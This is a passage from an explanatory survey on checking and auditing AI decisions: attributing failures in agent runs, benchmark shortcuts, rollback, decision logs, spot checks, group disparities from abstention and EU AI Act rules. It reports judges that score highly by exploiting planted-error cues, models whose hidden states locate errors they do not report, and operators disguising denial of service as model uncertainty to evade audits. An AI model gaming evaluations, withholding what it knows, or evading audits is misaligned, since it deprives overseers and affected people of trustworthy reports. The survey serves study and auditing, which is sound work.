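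Withholding every solution that contains a wrong step would be too strict if only the final answer matters. ProcessBench has 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions. Of these, 500 have the right final answer, and 241 of those 500 have no wrong step. A perfect step checker would accept only the 241 and withhold the other 259 right answers, while a perfect score for the final answer would accept all 500 without accepting any wrong answers. The strict rule makes sense for a proof, where every step has to hold. For a form with one field, the hospital should use a score for the whole answer to decide whether to accept "warfarin", and use the flagged step to show the pharmacist where to start reading.

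## Can the step that made an agent fail be found?

On short agent runs, the best current methods identify the exact step that caused the failure in about half of cases. On long runs, they do so in at most 40% of cases, and often far fewer. Most of the much higher scores come from tests in which the experimenters planted the errors.

A reader can check a maths solution from the page alone. An agent's run also contains tool calls, their results and often messages between several agents. If an agent reports that a website lacks some fact, someone has to visit the site to check.

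The error may also surface long after the agent made it. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assumes at step 5, without looking it up, that a network setting is 40. The agent uses this number in a calculation at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. The user then objects that the setting is 42. Agents also make harmless mistakes, such as a failed search that they repeat successfully, so the first mistake in a run is often not the one that made it fail.

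### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step to look for by a counterfactual test. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistake at step t with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if the new run succeeds. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

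t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

Suppose the hospital's agent misspells a drug name in a search at step 3 and corrects the spelling at step 4. At step 6 it opens the record of another patient with the same surname. At step 9 it retrieves a date of birth that doesn't match the form, but it carries on and enters "warfarin" at step 12. Step 6 is the decisive error, because opening the right record there would have prevented the failure, and spelling the drug name correctly at step 3 would not have.

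But the agent could still have recovered at step 9 by noticing the wrong date of birth and going back. Correcting step 9 would therefore also have turned failure into success, and step 6 is blamed only because the rule picks the earliest mistake. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes the decisive error as the earliest one that the system cannot recover from. Someone who applied that wording strictly might blame step 9. The choice affects the repair, because fixing step 6 means improving the patient search and fixing step 9 means adding an identity check.

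The test is also vague about what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes even the misspelling decisive, since a run that is correct from step 3 onwards succeeds. If the real agent continues from the corrected step instead, it might succeed on six attempts out of ten, and the definition doesn't specify how many successes are enough to make the step decisive.

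Some runs have no single decisive error. If an agent makes two independent mistakes that each ruin the result, the run still fails when only one is corrected. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the smallest set of steps whose correction would have made the run succeed, although they test their method on runs with only one step labelled as faulty.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a widely used collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for one research question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is hand-built, and its agents browse the web and read files. Its 58 runs have 5 to 130 steps.

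Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. This took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until they agreed. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts picked the most serious mistake, which was not necessarily the earliest decisive one. The labels are therefore human judgements about what would have happened if a step had been corrected, not results from corrected reruns.

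Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the labelled steps in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it sees the log grow one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then half of that half, until one step is left. These are averages over tests with and without the right answer to the original question:

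| Strategy | Right agent | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| Binary search | 41% | 20% | 7% |
| Random guessing | 21% | 19% | 4% |

The best overall accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it had trouble picking a single step out of so much text. The step-by-step method stops at the first mistake it detects, even if that mistake was harmless. On runs of more than 90 steps, all three strategies had close to 0% accuracy.

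The answers were still useful in aggregate. Across the long runs, every strategy correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, which might be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

### Tracing which steps used which

An error and its consequences can look equally wrong in a log. Newer methods try to tell them apart by working out which steps used the results of earlier ones.

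In Deng, Zheng and colleagues' *DeFA* (2026), software links each tool request to its result and each delegated task to the step that carried it out. A language model adds a link wherever a later step uses information from an earlier one. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. Finally, it judges from the log, without running the agent again, which correction would have saved the run.

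In one Who&When run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table with one of the rankings, which correctly had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, an assistant compared the two rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. Step 19 then gave the count as five, when the right count was six. DeFA linked the steps as 12 → 16 → 19 and identified step 16 as the faulty step, as the human experts had, because step 12 supplied the right information and step 19 only repeated the mistake.

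FALAT first gives a model the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but not the log of intermediate steps. The model works out how the agents should have approached the task without being misled by their flawed reasoning. It then reads the log, picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them. A later step may build on an earlier error, introduce a new one, correct one or lead nowhere. In the hospital run, the corrected spelling at step 4 would rule out step 3. FALAT keeps up to three candidates and checks whether correcting each would have produced the right answer. It then compares its choice with the steps up to two places away, in case one of them is the faulty step instead.

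Prompting alone has also improved a lot, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table gives the share of Who&When runs in which each method named the exact step. The ranges cover the different models tested:

| Method | Models | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, step by step | GPT-4o | 20% | 8% |
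| Prompting | GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| FALAT | GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax 2.5 | 38–46% | 22–29% |
| SIRCA | Five models, including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 | 40–52% | 22–31% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | 49–53% on all runs together | 17% on runs of 33 steps or more (GLM-5.2) |

These rows don't show that prompting a leading model beats tracing dependencies, because the methods used different models and Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested only 63 short and 28 long runs. The 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 would then be 11 of 28 runs.

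Tracing does better when both methods use the same model. With each of its three models, DeFA named the exact step 34 to 35 percentage points more often than the all-at-once method, but the lead shrinks to 9 or 10 points if an answer one step away also counts. The all-at-once method often named a step next to the decisive one, perhaps sometimes because the model miscounted the steps. An error of one step would matter little to a pharmacist reading the log, but it could ruin an automatic repair.

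DeFA's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues withheld the links from its final decision but kept the same candidate steps. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83% of runs, so DeFA failed more often by choosing the wrong candidate than by missing the right one.

A diagnosis that is right half the time can still be useful. Trace2Skill analyses an agent's past runs and then revises the agent's written instructions. When Deng and colleagues replaced its analysis of failures with DeFA's, accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the ordinary version.

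Another method, SIRCA, starts from a user's complaint and traces back to the steps that could have caused the problem. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 50 runs from telecommunications work, some with several root causes, and it found at least one labelled cause in 47% of the runs. More capable models didn't consistently do better.

The hidden states of small open models seem to contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. With the best prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the faulty step in 14% of the short runs, while a probe of its hidden states identified it in 48%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model can locate the error but doesn't report it. However, they trained the probe on labelled Who&When runs, where errors tend to come early, so the probe may have partly learned where errors usually occur.

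### Do the benchmarks reward finding the error?

Human labels take so long to produce that several newer benchmarks use planted errors. The experimenters add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes the agent go wrong at one step, then let the run continue, so they already know where the error is. But a planted error may leave traces that an agent's own mistakes don't.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, devised four tests of whether a high score shows that a judge compared the faulty step with the rest of the run. They define a cue as anything other than this comparison that reveals the label.

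*Input restriction* hides most of the run from a simple predictor and measures how often the predictor still finds the labelled step. Xu and Gao applied it to Who&When Pro, which succeeds Who&When and contains planted errors. Their classifier scored each step separately, based on its words, and picked the highest-scoring step. It found the error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1 found the error in only 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs, even though it was given each run in full.

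In one of these runs, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. Recognising the contradiction requires both steps, and the classifier was never given them together. The classifier may have detected traces of the planted instruction, or the faulty step may have been wrong enough to stand out on its own. Xu and Gao can't tell which, but either way a judge could get a top score without comparing steps.

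ALFAgent had an even simpler cue. Picking the last step with written reasoning found the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%), because the part of the run resumed after the error contained no reasoning.

*Cue following* tests whether a judge relies on a cue that exists. The experimenters move the cue, leave the error where it is and check whether the judge's answers change. Xu and Gao added plausible text about the task where reasoning was missing after the ALFAgent errors, so that the reasoning ran to the end. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9.

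Judges fine-tuned on ALFAgent's labels did far worse. Xu and Gao trained two Qwen models twice each, and all four judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original runs, so a hospital choosing a judge by its benchmark score would have picked one of them over GPT-4.1. With the added reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter judges lost 31 and 36 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter judges lost 98 and 99. The one-step classifier, which gets no information about where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points with the same added text. The fine-tuned judges had evidently learned to depend on that stopping point.

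But these judges moved at most 8.4% of their answers to the new last step. The other answers that went wrong picked different steps after the error. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have made these judges look sound, so the test also needs to measure the change in accuracy.

*Residual accuracy* is a judge's accuracy on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong. It can show ability that isn't visible in the total score. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both planted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 errors, but they had only 36 in common. GPT-4.1's residual accuracy was therefore 57%, since it was right on 46 of the 81 runs that the classifier got wrong.

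This figure can make a judge look better than it is, because it leaves out the errors that only the baseline finds. On one set of video-analysis runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors missed by a baseline that always blames the last step. But it missed 39 errors that the baseline found, so the baseline was better overall.

*Aggregation* checks whether a ranking survives a change in the mix of failures or in the scoring. On AFTraj, it explains the tie:

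| Failures | One-turn classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural failures (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The classifier leads by 17.6 points on planted errors, and GPT-4.1 leads by 34.5 on natural failures. If w is the share of planted errors, the two tie when

17.6 × w = 34.5 × (1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.66.

Planted errors make up 66% of the AFTraj test. A hospital's failures all occur naturally, so these results favour GPT-4.1 by a wide margin.

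The scoring formula can also make a judge look barely better than a predictor that blames every agent. On Aegis, where a judge has to name all the faulty agents, such a predictor scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit. When only a completely correct set counted, the predictor scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Planted and natural failures

Another method also does much better on planted failures than on natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the steps of a run by their words and fragments of words, such as parts of tool names and error messages. It found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of runs in Who&When Pro, where the failures were planted, but in only 27.1% of runs in TraceElephant and 37.5% in CatchBench, two collections of natural failures.

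The collections differ in size and run length as well as in whether errors were planted. Who&When Pro has 6,257 text runs to learn from, while the natural collections have 218 and 126. TraceElephant's runs average 27 steps, compared with 6 in Who&When Pro. CatchBench's average is under 9, so length explains less of the drop there. The method also transferred poorly to Who&When Pro systems left out of its training. It was right in 49.0% of their runs, and always blaming the last step would have been right in 49.4%.

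DeFA's scores of 76% to 80% on Who&When Pro should be read with similar caution. The all-at-once method scored 68% to 72% on the same runs with the same models, so most of the errors were easy to find without tracing.

In AFTraj, all the coding failures are planted and most of the failures in tool-using tasks are natural, so the type of task may account for some of the gap. Natural failures also contain cues. In a separate experiment, Xu and Gao trained a classifier on only each turn's speaker role, position, length and formatting, and it found the error in 63% of 320 natural failures. A benchmark of natural failures therefore needs the same four tests.

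### A range of steps with a guarantee

A method that can't reliably identify the faulty step can identify a range of steps instead. Feng and colleagues use conformal prediction, with a threshold set on labelled runs, to produce a range of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. Consecutive steps are easier for people to read than scattered ones, and a system can restart from the first step in the range.

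A language model first scores each step by how likely it is to be the decisive error. One version of the method, right filtration, removes steps from the end of the run. It adds up the scores from step 1 onwards, divides each running total by the number of steps in the whole run, and keeps the longest opening stretch for which the result stays within the threshold. Suppose a ten-step run begins with scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The running totals divided by ten are 0.05, 0.14, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.32, so a threshold of 0.30 keeps the first four steps.

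To set the threshold, Feng and colleagues compute the same total up to the decisive error in each labelled run. With 99 labelled runs and a target of 80%, the threshold is the 80th smallest total. If new runs come from the same source, the stretch contains the error with a probability between 80% and 81%, averaged over possible sets of labelled runs. Left filtration works the same way from the other end and keeps the last part of the run. Two-way filtration keeps the steps that both versions keep.

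The ranges are wide. On Who&When at the 80% target, the best version, right filtration, removed 31% of the steps on average. That would leave about 20 steps to read in a run of 29, the average length for Magentic-One. On maths problems with errors planted mostly near the start, right filtration removed up to 71%.

Better scores hardly narrowed the ranges. Feng and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a cheap judge is good enough. But it also means the ranges depend mostly on where in a run errors usually occur. If the judge gave every step the same score, right filtration would keep the same fraction of every run, starting from the first step.

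### Rolling an agent back

Feng and colleagues also used the ranges to restart failed runs. The system returns to its state at the first step of the range and tries again, with a record of the failed attempt in its prompt. A range from right filtration always begins at step 1, so the system has to start over. Left filtration allows a later restart, but on Who&When it removed only 12% of the steps, so a system that used it would repeat 88% of the average run.

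The experiment used school maths problems with planted errors, and 100 failed runs for each part of the run where the errors were concentrated. These are the shares of restarted runs that succeeded:

| Restart point | Errors mostly early | Mostly in the middle | Mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single most suspicious step | 76% | 67% | 71% |
| First step of the left-filtration range | 77% | 68% | 75% |

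Most restarted runs succeeded, but the differences between the two restart points are within the margin of error. Restarting from the most suspicious step went back far enough to include the error in 86% of the runs with middle or late errors, compared with 81% and 82% for left filtration. The guarantee lets a developer choose in advance the probability of going back far enough, but the experiment doesn't show that it rescues more runs.

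The success rates may also be higher than they would be for natural failures. The agents made mistakes because the experimenters told them to, and a restart presumably left that instruction out. If the hospital's agent opened the wrong record because it can't tell apart two patients with the same surname, it may well open the wrong one again after a restart.

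## How can accept, defer and abstain decisions be audited?

An auditor has to establish what the system decided in each case, which rule it was supposed to follow, whether it followed that rule, and whether the rule works. The auditor can establish the first three from a good log. To establish whether the rule works, someone also has to check answers that the system accepted, because nobody reviews those in normal use.

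### What the log should contain

For the patient whose doctor is "holding" warfarin, the hospital's log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input identifier | Record 20718, "blood thinner" field |
| Model and policy version | Model 3.1, policy 12 |
| Output and score | "warfarin", 0.72 |
| Threshold | 0.85 |
| Route taken | Deferred to a pharmacist |
| Reviewer's verdict | Wrong, warfarin is on hold |
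| Failure label | Misreading |
| Suspected step | 4 of 20 |

The score is below the threshold, so deferring was correct under the rule. The auditor can use the policy version to look up the approved rule and confirm that 0.85 was the right threshold that day.

An identifier alone may not be enough to reconstruct the case. Staff keep adding notes to patient records, so the hospital should save a copy of the text the model read. It should also save the model's output, because sampling can produce a different answer on a second run and the provider may later retire the model. If the score measures agreement among ten answers, the log should include all ten.

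The failure label and the suspected step are less certain than the other fields, so the log should record which person or method supplied each.

### Five properties of an auditable system

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, lists five properties that make such decisions reviewable:

| Property | What it would mean at the hospital |
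|---|---|
| Traceability | The auditor can identify the model version, test data, results and threshold policy |
| Replayability | The auditor can rerun the evaluation from saved commands, scores, labels and settings |
| Reconstructable thresholds | The auditor can work out the exact routing rule from stored thresholds and fallback behaviour |
| Observable calibration | The hospital measures how well scores match results instead of assuming that they do |
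| Policy kept separate from the model | The auditor can examine the scores and the routing rule independently |

There is little evidence that a real system can have these properties. Chandrasekaran, the paper's only author, who works at the company Simple Machine Mind, demonstrates them for one small BERT-based classifier. The classifier labels a short text "yes", "no" or "TBD" (needs review). Its decision record contains versions, probabilities, the threshold and the final route, but has no field for a reviewer's verdict, a failure label or a faulty step.

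The paper also shows how hard the properties are to achieve. It reports calibration errors of 0.034 and 0.041 for the same model on the same validation data because two scripts computed the error differently. An auditor therefore needs the procedure as well as the result. The final data files also don't record each example's source, so nobody can reconstruct the exact mix of sources.

The printed routing rule also has a flaw. It returns the most probable label if *any* label reaches its own threshold. Suppose "yes" needs 0.60 and "no" needs 0.30, and the model gives "yes" 0.50, "no" 0.35 and "TBD" 0.15. The rule returns "yes" because "no" reached its threshold, even though "yes" did not. An auditor with only the list of thresholds would probably expect a different result.

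An auditable system can still make many bad decisions. On the test data, the classifier answered "yes" or "no" in about 20% of the cases it should have marked "TBD" (2,872 of 14,064). Chandrasekaran describes the properties as aids to review, not a guarantee of correctness.

### Finding errors among accepted answers

Pharmacists give verdicts only on the cases they see. If the system accepts 70% of records, the log contains no verdicts on that 70%, and a wrong entry can go unnoticed until it harms a patient. The deferred cases aren't representative of the accepted ones, because the system chose them for being doubtful. Pre-launch tests on held-out cases, like those in READY, cover accepted answers but can't show what happens after the records change.

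The remedy is to have software pick some accepted answers at random and send them to a pharmacist. Suppose the system accepts 10,000 answers in a month. Of these, 9,000 are confident, with scores well above the threshold, and 1,000 are doubtful, with scores just above it. The hospital checks 1% of the confident answers and 10% of the doubtful ones:

| | Accepted | Checked | Wrong among those checked | Weight per error | Estimated errors |
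|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9,000 | 90 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Doubtful | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The weight is 1 divided by the chance that the hospital checks an answer of that kind. An error found in a 1% sample represents about 100 errors, and one found in a 10% sample represents about 10. The estimated error rate is 200/10,000, or 2%.

Dividing the errors found by the answers checked gives 11/190, or 5.8%. This is almost three times as high because doubtful answers make up more than half of the checked sample but only a tenth of all accepted answers. The log therefore also needs a field for each answer's chance of being checked. Kiyani and colleagues' method for adjusting thresholds during use divides by the checking rate for the same reason.

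The 2% is a rough estimate because half of it comes from a single wrong answer. The estimate would have been 1% if the pharmacist had found no errors among the 90 confident answers, and 3% with two errors. The exact 95% upper bound for one error in 90 is about 5.2%, which would mean more than 460 errors among the confident answers alone. The hospital could get a more precise estimate by combining several months of checks, as long as the model, the policy and the mix of records stayed the same.

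Moving some checks from doubtful to confident answers would also make the estimate slightly more precise. If the observed error rates are right, the best split of 190 checks is about 144 confident answers and 46 doubtful ones, which would lower the standard error from 1.04 to 0.90 percentage points. But the pharmacist would then find about six errors to correct instead of 11, so the hospital has to weigh a more precise estimate against more corrections.

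The checks depend on the pharmacist's verdicts being accurate. In the experiment with wildlife photographs, people did worse on the photographs the model got wrong when they could see its prediction. A pharmacist doing a spot check should therefore read the record and fill in the field before seeing the model's answer.

Abstentions need spot checks too, because an empty field doesn't show whether the system was too cautious. If the system uses a threshold to decide when to abstain, the hospital can save the withheld answers and have someone check a random sample. A model trained to write "I don't know" leaves no answer to check, so its abstentions are harder to audit.

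### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

When a system abstains more, the gap in accuracy between groups of patients can widen. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three image datasets and two text datasets. Each dataset contained a cue that usually indicated the right answer but misled the model for some groups.

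A model trained to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays can learn to look for a chest tube, a common treatment, instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients may still be undiagnosed, so they need the prediction most.

As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy were much less encouraging:

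- On photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour, this group's accuracy fell.
- On the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to half. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

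This happens because the worst groups have unusually many confident errors. A threshold removes the least confident answers first, so it leaves these errors in place. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each answer's score is its confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, a threshold of one standard deviation raises accuracy from 80% to 93% in one group but only from 60% to 68% in another, and lowers it from 40% to 32% in a third.

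Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst group, so abstention favoured the groups that were already doing well.

The text results come from BERT, which is much older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026, but the same mechanism could affect any model whose confident errors are concentrated in one group. In a newer Qwen model, a threshold set on easy questions failed on hard ones, which is a related problem but involves groups of questions rather than groups of people.

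Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. This training needs a group label for every example, and a hospital that rents its model can't do it. The hospital could instead send more of the affected group's cases to a pharmacist. Raising the threshold could make the remaining answers for that group less accurate if the model is most confident when it is wrong.

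An audit should therefore report both coverage and risk for each group. Low coverage matters in itself, because patients in that group more often wait for a review or get an empty field. Small groups also need a higher checking rate. If 200 of the 10,000 accepted answers concern one group, a 1% sample contains about two of them.

To make these comparisons, the hospital may need sensitive data such as patients' ethnic origin. European Union law already gave providers of high-risk AI systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends that basis to organisations that use these systems, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

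### Abstaining as a way to deny service

Some gaps between groups may be deliberate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its system marks their applications as "uncertain", and the lender then puts the applicants through slow reviews and extra demands until they give up. A regulator who counts only rejections would not detect this practice.

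Tests on small neural networks showed that an operator can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all five tests, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the drop in confidence.

A calibration check can reveal it, because the model is right more often in that group than its scores imply. The auditor sorts cases into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

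ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants get a confidence of 0.55 although the model is right about 95% of them. If they are the only cases in their bin, the gap there is 0.40, but it adds only 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012 to the ECE, so the auditor has to check each bin separately.

A dishonest operator could also send the auditor invented scores. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. The audit works as follows:

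1. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases.
2. The operator makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it.
3. For every reference case, the operator proves that the score came from that model.
4. The operator proves whether the gap in every bin is below a publicly known limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The method requires reference cases that include enough people from the affected group, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed that group's cases. A failed check can only justify further investigation. It doesn't prove bad intent, because ordinary models can also be badly calibrated.

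The published tests may also make detection look easier than it would be in practice. In one image test, the affected images made up 1% of the data. Changing the model's confidence on 1% of cases can shift the ECE by at most 0.02, but the ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Either the model's confidence also changed on other images, or affected images made up much more than 1% of the reference set.

The proofs took less than a second per case for the models that predicted loan repayment and income. For the largest image model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case, so 1,000 reference cases would take almost four days if run one after another. They tested no language models, and even a language model with 4 billion parameters is more than 100 times the size of that image model. The check also needs scores that are meant as probabilities, so it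 wouldn't work directly on semantic entropy.

Passing the check doesn't rule out abuse. An operator could leave the model and its calibrated scores unchanged but apply a stricter threshold to some applicants, or review their cases more slowly. To catch this, an auditor would have to recompute the routes from the decision log and compare coverage and waiting times between groups. The operator also has to prove that it uses the committed model for real applicants, not only for the reference cases.

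### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is on the market and in use.

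Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require logs to include a confidence score, a threshold or a route. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the article, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. The article sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must cover the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result, but they need not record those people's verdict.

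Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For most remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

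The article doesn't specify when a system should defer or abstain. Its duty to detect anomalies suggests checking accepted answers at random, because a hospital that reviews only deferred cases could miss a growing problem. Its wording on automation bias covers only some of the risks. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, for example, clinicians missed needed treatments more often after the system withheld its output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

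Neither article applies yet in December 2026. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, and the dates are now:

| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The hospital's form-filler could fall under the second row if it counts as a medical device, but a simple administrative tool might not be high-risk. Systems in use before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

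The amended Act also gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their work. An equality body that suspected selective abstention could request this documentation through the market surveillance authority. But if the operator never logged scores and thresholds, the documentation might not show whether the suspicion was correct.

Technical standards could fill in the missing detail. Providers that follow a harmonised (officially recognised) standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. The others were still in development.

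Two draft standards cover logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international one had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* covers terms, requirements and guidance for all sectors, and is listed for publication in May 2027. Neither draft's public summary mentions abstention. For now, a hospital that wants to audit abstentions has to write its own log specification, including the score, the threshold and the chance of a spot check.
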